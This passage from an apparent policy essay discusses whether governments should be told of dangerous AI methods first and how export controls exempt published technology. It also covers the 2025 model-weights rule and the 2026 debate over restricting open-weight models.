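Telling a government first also has risks. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could gain from a weakness nobody else knows about. In this case it warned the public. On 2 December it urged a rapid change of encryption and mentioned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. But the public depends on the agency making that choice every time. VandeHei also reports that the administration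 has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, in what amounts to a secret system of regulation. Developers and voters can't judge whether its decisions are sound if they don't know about them.

### What the law allows

Export controls mostly stop applying to a dangerous method once somebody publishes it. US rules have long excluded published technology and software, as well as most basic research intended for publication. A company may therefore need a licence to send a secret technique to one foreign customer, but not to post it publicly.

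The US government kept this distinction when it tried to control models. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. China's draft export controls of October 2026 also exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. The exemptions are practical, since a government can't recall a published paper, but they also mean that export law doesn't discourage developers from publishing.

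In 2026 American policymakers debated whether to restrict open-weight models directly. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies warned them about the risks of powerful open models. Researchers, startups and other supporters of open models replied that competition and scientific progress depend on broad access. Companies that sell closed models would gain from restrictions on open ones, so their warnings deserve some suspicion, though they may still be correct. A bigger problem is that an American ban would not bind Chinese developers, who now make most of the strongest open models.

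A law to control a method would have to apply before publication. The United States already has such a law for nuclear weapons, under which some design information is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Few people outside government have a legitimate need for that information, but almost every AI developer could use a better training method. Officials would also have to review the work of many thousands of researchers to find the few papers worth stopping.
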